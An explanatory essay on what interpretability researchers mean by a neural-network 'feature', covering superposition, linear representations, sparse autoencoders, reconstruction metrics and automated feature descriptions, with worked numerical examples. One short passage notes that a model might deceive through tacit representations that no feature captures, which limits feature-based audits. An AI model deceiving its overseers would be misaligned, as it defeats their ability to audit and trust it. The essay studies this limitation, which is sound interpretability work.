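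Superposition makes both conditions harder to meet. Two random directions in a space of *n* neurons typically overlap by about 1/√*n*, which is 0.04 for 512 neurons but 0.27 for 14, so reading a feature from a small group brings in more interference from other features. A single feature is also less likely to mediate the correlation between two groups of neurons, because groups that share one feature probably share many others. Even among texts that are all in Arabic script, the groups may still be correlated through topic or grammar. A set of features might mediate between them, but then each group would have to determine every feature in the set.

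Failing these conditions is not evidence against a feature's role in the network. Later layers can use a feature that only one neuron carries, or a direction that makes sense only when all of its neurons are considered together. Meeting the conditions also does not show that the network uses a feature.

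## What researchers claim when they postulate a feature

Researchers who agree on all the evidence about a direction may still disagree about whether it is a feature, because they define "feature" differently. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in their work on superposition and found problems with each.

The broadest definition of a feature is any function of the input. This makes features easy to find but includes too much. For example, if a network computes how strongly an image resembles a cat and how strongly it resembles a car, the sum and difference of these two numbers also count as features, but Elhage and colleagues regard them as mixtures of features.

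A narrower definition limits features to properties that people can understand. Researchers could then justify a feature by describing it and testing the description on new inputs. But the definition excludes any variable that people have no concept for, such as an unrecognised chemical structure that AlphaFold might rely on. Whether a direction counts as a feature would also depend on human knowledge, since the direction for that structure would become a feature once a chemist recognised it.

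Elhage and colleagues mostly had a third definition in mind: a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear reliably in sophisticated vision models. If a small model represents a property only in polysemantic neurons, calling that property a feature means predicting that a larger model would have a neuron for it. Elhage and colleagues concede that this definition is slightly circular, and they think it is probably important not to settle on one too early.

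The prediction is also hard to refute, because if a larger model has no such neuron, a defender can always reply that the model was not large enough. Finding such a neuron would be evidence about the larger model, but a researcher would still have to show that the smaller model has the same property.

### Linear representation, weak and strong

Most researchers in this field expect each feature to lie along a direction in activation space, however they define a feature. Elhage and colleagues divide this expectation into two hypotheses. The first, decomposability, is that researchers can describe a network's activations using features whose meanings do not depend on one another's values. The second, linearity, is that each feature has a direction and the network's activation vectors are weighted sums of these directions, like the output of an SAE's decoder. The features may still be complicated,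 nonlinear functions of the input.

Whether a representation is linear depends on which quantities researchers treat as features. Suppose two neurons encode a compass heading θ as (cos θ, sin θ). The activation vector moves around a circle as the heading changes, so no single direction gives the heading. But if the features are cos θ and sin θ, each has its own neuron and the representation is linear.

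The phrase "the direction of a feature" is ambiguous. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch counts at least three things researchers have meant by a linear representation. One source of confusion is that the direction a layer adds for a feature can differ from the direction a later neuron needs to read it. Suppose a layer adds (1, 0) when feature A is active and (0.6, 0.8) when feature B is active. A later neuron with weights (1, 0) gets 1 from A but also 0.6 from B. To respond to A and ignore B, it needs weights such as (1, −0.75), which give 1 for A and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for B.

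Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that networks represent many features as directions, and the strong version is that they represent essentially all the variables they compute with this way. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, because however many directions researchers confirm, networks could still represent other variables in a different form. A method that looks only for directions is also unlikely to find these exceptions.

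When a model can state a fact but researchers have found no latent for it, some infer that their dictionary is too small and that many more features remain to be found. This follows only if the strong version is true, and a network must represent each thing it can recall with a direction.

A commenter on Smith's essay asked whether the strong version also requires the operations on these directions to be linear. The commenter thought the strong version would have little content if the operations could be substantially nonlinear, and expected it to be false anyway, because people use neural networks precisely to learn strange functions that they could not have designed themselves.

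### Variables without a simple meaning

Many researchers who use SAEs also assume that each direction stands for one thing that a person can understand in isolation. Smith calls this the monosemanticity assumption and points out that it could be false even if the strong linear hypothesis and the superposition hypothesis were both true.

Smith's example is the counter in a program's loop. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count to stop at the right moment. The count is a real variable with a precise role, but it need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a variable, a researcher who looked at the texts on which it was most active might find nothing in common among them and dismiss the variable as uninterpretable. To recognise the counter, the researcher would have to understand the procedure that uses it. Language models may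 not contain loop counters, but Smith thinks that ruling them out would require a very strong claim about how shallow the models' computations are.

It is also unclear what counts as one meaning. "Dog" could be a single concept or a combination of breeds, and "greyhound" could be simpler or more complex than "dog". A network might have a direction for each breed, a direction for dogs in general with adjustments for breed, or both.

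A latent's meaning may vary with the computation in which it is used. Smith examined how small language models handle relative clauses, as in "the keys that the man lost are here", where "are" has to agree with "keys", several words earlier. Some latents appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the examples that activated them most strongly across the dataset suggested narrower roles. Smith argues that these examples do not establish what a latent means within a particular computation. A description based only on strongly activating text could therefore be accurate and still miss what the latent does in that computation.

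### Tacit representation

A network may also behave as though it knows something that none of its features represents. Smith takes this point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who objected to the assumption that every piece of knowledge in a system must have an explicit internal representation. Dennett used the term "tacit representation" for cases where a system is simply disposed to behave in the right way.

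A network could store the rule for how a knight moves in chess and look it up, but some other process would then have to apply the rule. If that process also needed a stored rule, the same problem would arise again. Some process must therefore produce legal moves without consulting a representation of the rule, and such a process might handle knights directly.

Smith's other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it chooses move A over move B because A led to better positions in a search 200 moves deep, some variable will record the choice, but there may be no variable that represents the reason, which lies in the search as a whole.

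Tacit representation matters most to researchers who want a complete inventory of features. Even if a very large catalogue contained no direction that represents deception, for instance, the model might still be able to deceive, because it could represent deception tacitly. Smith therefore distinguishes using features to find worrying behaviour, which he thinks may work well, from using them to guarantee its absence.

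### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even if all the variables in a network are directions, a method that studies activations may find the wrong directions. Some researchers distinguish features of the activations, which describe a layer's statistical structure as compactly as possible, from features of the model, which are the variables the network computes with. One could define features of the activations as those that minimise the number of bits needed to describe the activation vectors, and features of the model as those that give the simplest diagram of how earlier variables affect later ones, with the fewest connections.

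Activations preserve patterns in the data, including patterns that the network does not use. Suppose a network receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and adds them. In its data, *y* always happens to equal *x*², but the network would add any other pair just as well. A researcher who plots the network's activations will find that they lie on a curve, so one number is enough to describe each activation. The curve is real, but it reflects the data rather than how the network adds.

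The network's own calculations can also produce activation patterns that later layers don't use. Suppose a layer has three neurons that compute ReLU(*x*), ReLU(*x* − 1) and ReLU(*x* − 2), and the next layer adds them with weights 1, 2 and 2. For *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the activation vectors are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), and the weighted sums are 0, 1, 4 and 9, which equal *x*². The next layer uses the direction (1, 2, 2), or (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) after scaling to length 1.

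If the four inputs are equally common, the activations vary most along a different direction, about (0.78, 0.57, 0.26). This direction accounts for 95% of their variance, but its readings are 0, 0.78, 2.13 and 3.74, which rise much less steeply than the squares. A researcher who relied on explained variance would probably choose it and miss the direction that the next layer reads. Checking the next layer's weights is easy here, but it would be much harder in a layer of thousands of neurons that performed many such calculations at once, with each neuron taking part in several.

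Defenders of SAEs have replied that a layer's activations are a sensible place to start because they contain all the information available to later layers. They add that researchers can test whether the network uses a direction by changing the activations along it. Critics accept that such tests provide some evidence, but doubt that the tests can distinguish the network's own variable from a direction that merely overlaps with it. They would prefer to use information about later computation when first choosing the features.

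Some newer methods learn features from several layers together, or learn to predict a block's output from its input. But if a block merely rotates a curve that came from the data, the curve is present in both its input and its output, and such a method can still divide it into features that the network does not use. Studying the weights alone is not enough either, because identical weights could separate cats from dogs or safe requests from dangerous ones. A researcher has to look at the inputs to find out what a network distinguishes.

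### Six features or nine

Smith gives a simple case in which two dictionaries fit the same activations. Suppose each image contains a circle, triangle or square that is red, blue or green. A network could represent these images with six features, three for colour and three for shape, or with nine, one for each combination.

Suppose the layer adds a colour direction to a shape direction, and all six directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A red square then produces the vector red + square. An SAE with six separate latents reconstructs it using two of them, each at strength 1. An SAE with nine combined latents uses only one, with direction (red + square)/√2 and strength √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the combined one is sparser, so training favours it if the dictionary has room for nine latents, even if every later layer reads colour and shape separately.

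Researchers who train larger dictionaries to find more features may therefore get combinations of features they have already found. In the extreme case, an SAE with one latent for every activation vector in its training data would reconstruct all the vectors perfectly without explaining any of them.

Sparsity sometimes favours separate latents over combined ones. If an image contains *k* colours and *k* shapes, each pairing of a colour with a shape may activate its own combined latent. This takes *k*² combined latents but only 2*k* separate ones. The table gives the totals when each colour and shape is active at strength 1 and the combined latents contribute equally.

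| Colours and shapes present | Separate latents active | Their total strength | Combined latents active | Their total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 of each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 3 of each | 6 | 6 | 9 | 4.24 |

The two dictionaries have the same number of active latents at two of each, and the separate one has fewer from three onwards. The combined dictionary still has the lower total strength, which is what the standard SAE penalty measures, in all three cases. Which features are preferred therefore depends partly on the researcher's measure of sparsity. Under either measure, the network might use the less sparse dictionary.

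If the SAE's training data contain no green triangles, a dictionary with one latent per colour-shape combination will have no latent for them. It could reconstruct a green triangle as green square + blue triangle − blue square, but an SAE cannot use negative strengths. A dictionary with separate colour and shape latents would reconstruct a green triangle easily. Reconstructing unseen combinations well would be good evidence that the layer's activations have separate colour and shape components, but not that later layers read them separately.

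Some defenders of SAEs think the choice between six features (one for each of three colors and three shapes) and nine (one for each combination) matters little. The effect of "red" on a later layer is the combined effect of red circles, red triangles and red squares, so someone who knows the nine effects can work out the six. They also argue that the network has no human concepts and that researchers are translating its activity into terms people understand. Knowing that a model represents red squares is useful even if it handles redness and squareness separately.

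Critics answer that the same reasoning would justify going back to individual neurons. Neuron activations contain all the information in a layer with no reconstruction error, and a researcher who knew enough about later layers could work out the features from them. A good dictionary is supposed to identify those features so that the researcher doesn't have to. If a dictionary has separate features for color and shape, a later neuron that responds to red needs only one connection. If it has a feature for each combination of color and shape, the neuron needs three, one for each shape, and the difference grows with the number of shapes.

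### Vehicle and content

Researchers also use "feature" both for something inside a network and for something in its input. They might say that a feature has a large weight on neuron 12, and then that the feature is the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the philosophical distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal component that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as a curve, a bridge or positive sentiment. Williams had earlier applied this distinction to interpretability in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024).

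An SAE produces candidate vehicles of representation, and researchers then have to establish what content each one has, if any. An unnamed feature may represent something nobody has identified, or it may be a direction that represents nothing.

Philosophers disagree about what determines a state's content. Candidates include the inputs that activate the state, its effects on behaviour, and its relations to other states. A state that is active when a cat is present might represent cats, animals in general or cat-shaped things, and ordinary examples may fit all three. Williams and colleagues describe representations as components whose function is to carry information and so produce appropriate behaviour. On that view, a correlation with cats is not enough, because the rest of the system must also use the state in a way that makes sense if it stands for cats.

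The Arabic latent is active on Arabic script, which Persian also uses. If it is equally active on Persian text, but its main effect even there is to make Arabic words more likely, then its inputs suggest that it represents the script, while its outputs suggest that it represents the Arabic language. Researchers would need to decide which kind of evidence counts before they could say that either description was correct.

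Someone could know the content of every active feature and still not know what the model represents as a whole. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts, such as "kill" and "humans", from propositions, which combine concepts into something that can be true or false. A system with both concepts active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Chalmers also distinguishes what a system currently represents in its activations from inactive beliefs stored in its weights. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, also separates the content of weights from the content of activation vectors, and suggests that a network may use several kinds of representational vehicle at once. A correct inventory of the directions in one layer might therefore cover only some of the network's representations.

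### Real parts or useful summaries

Researchers who agree on these distinctions can still disagree about whether a network has one correct set of features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the realist view that networks contain implicit explanations researchers can extract. On this view, a proposed feature can describe the network incorrectly even if it is convenient.

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists explain organisms in terms of organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real mechanism. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose. One test of this view and the realist one is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. A realist will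 ask which dictionary is correct, whereas Williams and colleagues allow that each may be right for a different purpose. Their view also fits more easily with the finding that separate training runs often produce different latents.

Even on this view, a summary fails if it reconstructs activations well but does not help anyone predict or change the network's behaviour. The views differ about what remains to be settled when two decompositions perform equally well on every such test.

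MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) drew a related distinction between intervening variables and hypothetical constructs in psychology, where researchers were explaining behaviour with unobserved quantities such as drive and habit strength. An intervening variable is shorthand for a relation among measurements. The electrical resistance of a wire is an example, because its value only tells us how much current a given voltage will produce. A hypothetical construct is a supposed entity or process, such as the electron, and it has what they call surplus meaning, which goes beyond the measurements that support it.

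Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs need different justifications. An intervening variable is valid if the measured relation holds, and the only remaining question is whether it is convenient. For example, the psychologist Clark Hull calculated habit strength from the number and size of an animal's rewards and two measures of timing. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that one could group the terms of his formula in 15 equivalent ways, each with its own set of intervening variables, and the data would fit all of them equally well. A hypothetical construct can be false even if the data are exactly as predicted. The theory that a gas consists of small moving particles implies the law relating its pressure to its volume, but the law could hold even if the theory were false.

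A latent's strength is an intervening variable: the encoder calculates it from the activations, so nobody can sensibly deny that it exists. Researchers who say that the network uses the latent to keep track of Arabic text are proposing a hypothetical construct. Their claim could be false even if the SAE reconstructed every activation perfectly.

MacCorquodale and Meehl warned that theorists shift, without noticing, from using a term as shorthand to using it as the name of something real. Psychoanalysts introduced libido as a general term for sexual needs, but later wrote of it as flowing, being dammed up and turning into anxiety. These explanations require something that behaves like a fluid, which the original definition did not mention and the nervous system does not appear to contain. Interpretability researchers risk making the same shift when they introduce "the Arabic latent" as the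 name of a calculation and then explain the model's output by saying what the Arabic feature detected and caused.

MacCorquodale and Meehl's remedy was to state the supposed properties openly and check them against what is known at the next level down. Psychologists in 1948 could seldom do this because they knew too little about the brain, but interpretability researchers can inspect a network's weights and activations.

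Neuroscientists face the same choice when they record many neurons and summarise their activity with a few shared patterns. In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, Humphries (2020) distinguishes a weak principle, that such summaries are convenient tools, from a strong principle, that the brain computes with the shared patterns. Under the strong principle, a neuron that fires just before a mouse turns left does so because it contributes heavily to the pattern that means "left", not because it is tuned to left turns. Neuroscientists usually look for fewer dimensions than neurons, while SAEs usually have more latents than neurons, but in both cases researchers go from a compact summary to a claim about computation.

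Humphries argues that a compact summary is necessary for the strong principle but not enough to establish it, and that compactness depends on choices in the analysis. Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and found that 128 components accounted for about 86% of the variance. They considered this number large, but it is only about 1% of the maximum. Humphries shows that 128 could be an overestimate, because the method was linear and a linear method needs extra dimensions to capture a curved surface. It could also be an underestimate, because the recording had only two frames a second and would have missed faster differences between neurons.

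He finds better evidence in an experiment on leeches by Briggman and colleagues. The researchers first looked at neurons individually and found some that behaved very differently depending on whether the leech's nervous system was producing the pattern for swimming or for crawling, but exciting or suppressing those neurons did not change which pattern occurred. They then used the low-dimensional summary to find a different neuron, the one that contributed most to separating the two patterns. Suppressing it strongly favoured swimming, and exciting it favoured crawling.

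Even this is inconclusive, because changing one neuron can disturb activity elsewhere, and that disturbance may be what changes the behaviour. Humphries concludes that both principles probably hold in the brain. Circuits that control simple movements or track the direction of the head seem to work with a few shared variables, while the visual system has to represent too many different things for a few variables to be enough.

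## How much of the activations the features account for

If a few latents can rebuild a layer's activations, the dictionary is at least a good summary of them. Researchers usually measure this with explained variance, which compares the errors of the reconstruction with how much the activation vectors vary:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation vector x, x̄ is the average activation vector, and both sums run over the same tokens. Researchers also report the average number of latents active per token, because a high score is less impressive if reaching it takes hundreds of latents.

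Loss recovered measures how much of the network's predictive performance survives when researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers measure it with the original activations, with the reconstructions, and with the layer set to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_original)

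The three-neuron layer produced the vectors (3, 4, 2), (0, 0, 2), (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0) on four tokens. Suppose an SAE has only one latent, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). It reconstructs the first two neurons perfectly and always gives zero for the third, so its squared error is 4 on each of the first two tokens and 0 on the others. The average vector is (1.5, 2, 1), and each of the four vectors is at a squared distance of 7.25 from it. Explained variance is therefore 1 − 8/29, or 72%. The latent is active on two of the four tokens, so an average of 0.5 latents are active per token.

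Loss recovered could be anything from 0 to 100% for the same SAE, depending on which neurons the rest of the network uses. The reconstruction works as well as the original activations if the network uses only the first two neurons, but no better than zeros if it uses only the third. In an intermediate case, the loss might be 3.0 with the original activations, 3.1 with the reconstructions and 3.5 with zeros, so the SAE recovers 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. The percentage depends heavily on the loss with zeros. If zeroing the layer raised the loss to 11 instead, the same increase of 0.1 from using the reconstructions would count as 99% recovered.

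### Published figures

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that their SAE with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss in a one-layer model, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would take more latents than the last. They also doubted that all the latents behind the 79% were interpretable. A stricter test would replace each latent's strength with the strength a language model predicts from a written description. They estimated that doing this for 100,000 latents on a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

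Later figures for variance explained depend on the text as well as the dictionary. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on text from one domain with Gemma Scope, a public collection of general-purpose SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The specialised SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance with the same number of active latents and recovered more of the loss. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what text it was measured on.

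Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more serious problem. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. A few entries of this vector, which the model uses to direct its attention, become enormous on a few tokens. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied lay along a single direction. An SAE can therefore score very well by rebuilding that direction almost perfectly, even if it does badly on everything else.

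The arithmetic is simple. If a share *w* of the variance lies along the main direction, then:

total unexplained = w × (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

In the model Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is 99.89%. The SAE left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, but that variance is only 0.11% of the total, so the usual score was 99.96%. The score can even put dictionaries in the wrong order:

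| Model | Variance along main direction | Explained variance, total | Explained variance, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78% |

The size of this effect varies between public dictionaries. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the main direction was typically about twice the total unexplained share. For the original Gemma Scope, the two shares were nearly equal. For Qwen Scope, the share outside the main direction was about a hundred times the total, but the two were nearly equal once Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme values.

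The model relies on the main direction, so an SAE has to reproduce it, but this direction can be found without a dictionary. When Delisle and Tan removed it before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, the error in the remaining directions fell by a third in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models. The damage to Qwen's predictions fell by 44%, although total explained variance rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%.

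The SAEs captured real structure beyond the main direction. Delisle and Tan compared them with principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen to capture as much variance as possible. The best 64 components for each token left 36% of GPT-2's remaining variance unexplained, while an SAE with 64 active latents left 14%. The SAE had an advantage, though, because it could choose from four times as many directions.

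Replacing the activations with the standard SAEs' reconstructions raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 across nine models, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by 8% to 21%. These were small SAEs trained on 5 million tokens, and larger ones might do better, but a high explained variance evidently does not mean that the model still works as before.

### Why a good reconstruction is weak evidence

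A researcher can always improve reconstruction by allowing more latents. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that SAEs with 1,536, 3,072 and 6,144 latents left 17.6%, 14.9% and 13.1% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. With 3,072 latents, doubling the number active per token from 64 to 128 reduced the unexplained share from 14.9% to 11.3%. Neither change makes it more likely that any particular latent corresponds to something in the network.

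A dictionary with one latent for every training vector would have the best possible scores for both accuracy and sparsity, even though it would only copy the data. Testing on new text would detect this copying, but it would be less effective at detecting a dictionary that stores many common combinations.

Good reconstruction also does not identify a unique dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained five kinds of sparse dictionary on the same vision model, with about 30 latents active at a time. All five explained 93–96% of the variance, but on one measure the agreement between separate training runs ranged from 0.67 to 0.90. In the benchmark SAEBench (2025), Karvonen and colleagues found that a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy did not reliably make latents better at detecting or separating concepts. Dictionaries with high scores can also be poor at recovering features known in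 advance.

### Counting the bits

One remedy is to count the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a layer's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token, lists which latents are active and how strongly. The description length is the total number of bits sent, and the best dictionary is the one with the shortest description length among those that are accurate enough.

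If *k* latents are active out of *D*, and each strength takes *B* bits, a token costs at most about:

k × (B + log₂ D) bits

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify each active latent. For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active per token and 7 bits per strength, the total is 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 entries of the activation vector directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits.

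Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with one direction for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They say this takes 13,993 bits per token, but their formula gives about 2,006. They appear to have multiplied the logarithm by the 7 bits instead of adding them. The SAE needs fewer bits either way, and neither figure includes the dictionary itself, which would be impossibly large.

A fuller count also includes the bits needed to send the dictionary and the errors. The table gives this count for 1 million tokens, assuming 7 bits per dictionary weight. Because the SAE explains 93% of the variance, sending its errors takes about 1.9 fewer bits per entry than sending the original activations, if the errors follow a bell curve and are spread evenly over the 768 entries.

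| Method | Code, bits per token | Dictionary, bits per token | Error, bits per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 768 entries themselves | 5,376 | 0 | 0 | 5,376 |
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 1,405 | 134 | 3,903 | 5,442 |
| One direction per token | 27 | 5,376 | 0 | 5,403 |

Including the dictionary in the description length removes the advantage of storing one direction per token, but including the error removes almost all of the SAE's advantage too. With billions of tokens, the dictionary would add almost nothing per token, and the SAE's total would still be only about 1% below that of the raw activations. The SAE gives a much shorter description only if we can discard the error without losing anything important.

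Ayonrinde and colleagues set a tolerance for error and compare only dictionaries that meet it. The tolerance can be a limit on the increase in the network's loss, which is more relevant if the aim is to explain what the network does. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried to minimise the total information in the SAE and the data together. They gave up because dictionaries with hundreds of latents active per token could have lower totals than sparser ones, and the totals did not match how interpretable the latents seemed.

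*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats SAEs as compression but counts only the active latents and the error, leaving out the dictionary as shared infrastructure. On those two measures alone, one direction per token would again look ideal. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish description length from the number of things an explanation postulates, and warn that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Counting directions, for example, would favour GPT-2's 768 entries over any larger dictionary.

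Description length gives sensible results in some simple cases. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared SAEs that had equal reconstruction error. Those with many active latents learned small fragments, and very sparse ones learned whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description length learned pen strokes that several digits could share.

It also gives a rule for when a combination of properties should have its own latent. Suppose two properties each occur on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, recording which are present takes 0.94 bits per input with two latents and 0.95 with a third for the combination, so the third isn't worth adding. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, the third latent reduces the total from 0.94 bits to 0.69, so it is worth adding. Like a preference for sparsity, though, this rule depends on how often the properties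 occur together, not on whether the network reads them separately.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Gao and colleagues (2024) found that as SAEs grew, their reconstruction error seemed to approach a floor above zero. This suggests that the error doesn't come only from features too rare for the dictionary to have learned, since a larger dictionary should remove that kind of error.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the errors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear function from the activation vector to the error vector on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000. It predicted 15–72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. A similar function predicted 70–95% of the variance in the size of the error.

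A missing latent can make an SAE's error predictable. The one-latent SAE's error, for example, is always the third neuron's activation, which is a linear function of the activation vector. In the real SAEs, the predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, as we would expect if larger dictionaries added missing latents.

By contrast, the part of the error that a linear function could not predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the dictionary grew, with the number of active latents held fixed. In other layers it shrank slightly. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one Gemma SAE's error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left more of the variance unexplained (59%, compared with 54% for the other), and language models could describe its latents slightly less well.

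Those differences are small, and the unpredictable part has some structure, since an SAE can explain 41% of it. A poor encoder could also cause these errors by choosing the wrong latents from a good dictionary. To check this, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but chose the active latents with a slower search. Total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the unpredictable part hardly changed. The encoder is probably not the main cause, although the search wasn't guaranteed to find the best latents either.

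The reconstruction error also affects the network. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction restored predictive performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. The errors were also concentrated on certain tokens, and larger SAEs mostly failed on the same ones as smaller SAEs. A dictionary with a high average score might therefore account for little of the activations on the passages a researcher wants to understand.

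### Features that occupy several dimensions

Some of what SAEs miss may be features that don't lie along single directions. Engels and others had earlier found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. A circle suits the days of the week because Monday follows Sunday. If the seven days were equally spaced, moving forward one day would mean turning about 51 degrees. The angle would represent the day, so the feature would need a plane rather than a single direction.

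An SAE can reconstruct this circle perfectly with seven latents, one per day, each active alone at strength 1. Using horizontal and vertical coordinates instead would take four latents, since strengths can't be negative, and their total strength would be between 1 and 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours one latent per day. A researcher would find seven clear features and could miss that they form one cycle, though the angles between their directions still show the order.

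No finite number of latents, used one at a time, can exactly reconstruct activations that encode a continuous quantity such as a compass heading. Seven evenly spaced directions would leave 6.4% of the variance unexplained, and 36 would leave 0.25%. The score improves as the dictionary grows, but each latent represents a section of the circle with arbitrary boundaries, rather than the heading itself.

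These cases count against the strong linear hypothesis unless the two coordinates are treated as separate features, but neither coordinate means much without the other. A more natural response is to let a feature occupy a plane or a larger subspace. Ayonrinde and colleagues require only that an explanation's parts make sense separately and add up, and a group of directions read together can meet that requirement. But in small recurrent networks, Csordás and colleagues (2024) found "onion-like" features that were not confined to any linear subspace.

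It is still unclear how common such features are in language models. If activations are sums of nearly perpendicular one-dimensional features, a linear function of an activation vector should predict its squared length well. Engels and colleagues found that this prediction was almost perfect for whole activation vectors and less accurate for the unpredictable part of the SAEs' error. So single directions may account for most of the activity in these layers, and the exceptions may be concentrated in what the SAEs leave out.

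### Explaining features without explaining neurons

Even if a dictionary reconstructs a layer perfectly and every latent has a clear meaning, individual neurons can still be hard to explain. If a neuron has sizeable weights on hundreds of unrelated latents, knowing what each latent means does not give a simple account of when the neuron is active or why it correlates with another neuron, which is what features were postulated to explain.

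The weights do seem spread out this way. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* reports that a "significant majority" of latents were fairly dense, contrary to the initial expectation that many would depend on only a few neurons. The Arabic latent has sizeable weights on 27 of 512 neurons. If that were typical of all 4,096 latents, each neuron would have sizeable weights in about 216 of them on average.

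The problem is smaller on any single token, because few latents are active. If 20 were active, only about one would have a sizeable weight on a given neuron, though the smaller weights of the others could still add up. A researcher could then explain fairly briefly why the neuron was active on that token, even if no short description covered all the text that activates it.

Correlations over all text are harder to explain. If the latents are uncorrelated, each one's contribution to the covariance of two neurons is the product of its weights on them and the variance of its strength. Suppose a latent is active at strength 5 on 0.13% of tokens, the share of Arabic text in the training data, and has a weight of 0.2 on each of two neurons whose activations have variance 1. It raises both neurons by a full standard deviation when it is active, but adds only 0.0013 to their correlation over all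 text. It would take more than 200 such latents to produce a correlation of 0.3, though some of that correlation could come from the part of the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct.

The objection therefore holds against a researcher who observes an overall correlation between two neurons, finds one latent with weight on both, and concludes that this latent explains the correlation. It is weaker if the researcher observed that the neurons' activations rise together on a particular kind of text, because one latent can account for most of that rise.

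Someone who wants to explain what the layer does for the rest of the network can also reply that individual neurons are the wrong target. Later layers receive weighted sums of the neurons, and some differences between activation vectors may disappear in those sums. A dictionary that explains the sums could then be adequate even if every neuron remained hard to describe. But this leaves the neurons' own activity unexplained. That activity depends on the weights connecting earlier layers to the neurons, and an SAE trained only on the neurons' outputs has no access to those weights.

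## Describing a feature, and features without a name

Even a dictionary that reconstructs a layer perfectly comes without labels, so researchers have to work out what each latent represents from the texts that activate it. An older approach was to check which concepts from a fixed list matched a network's activity, but Feldhus and Kopf point out that such a list can miss anything new the network has learned (*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, 2025). Reading examples avoids this problem, but people can't do this for millions of latents. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL, and researchers now routinely use language models to describe latents too.

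### How a latent gets its description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) illustrate the procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* with a latent that responds to words about going back. They ran a language model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded each latent's activation on every token. For each latent, they collected 40 snippets, each 32 tokens long, in which it was active. The examples for the going-back latent include "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

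Next, they marked the active tokens in each snippet, listed how strongly each one activated the latent, and asked another language model, the explainer, for a short description of the pattern. The explainer's description was prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. A scorer, which can be the same model as the explainer, then used this description to predict which of some new snippets activate the latent. In the illustration, it accepts three, including "We needed to go back" and "The term 'regression' was", and rejects two, one about a baritone and one about students entering something.

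The description depends on which snippets the explainer sees. For one latent, the strongest examples led to a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, which was 74% accurate on new snippets. Examples from the whole range of strengths led to a broader description that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and was 93% accurate. For another latent, the strongest examples worked better. They suggested descriptions of food, which scored 89%, while the wider sample produced a vague remark about prepositions and articles that scored 54%, barely better than guessing.

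### Scoring a description
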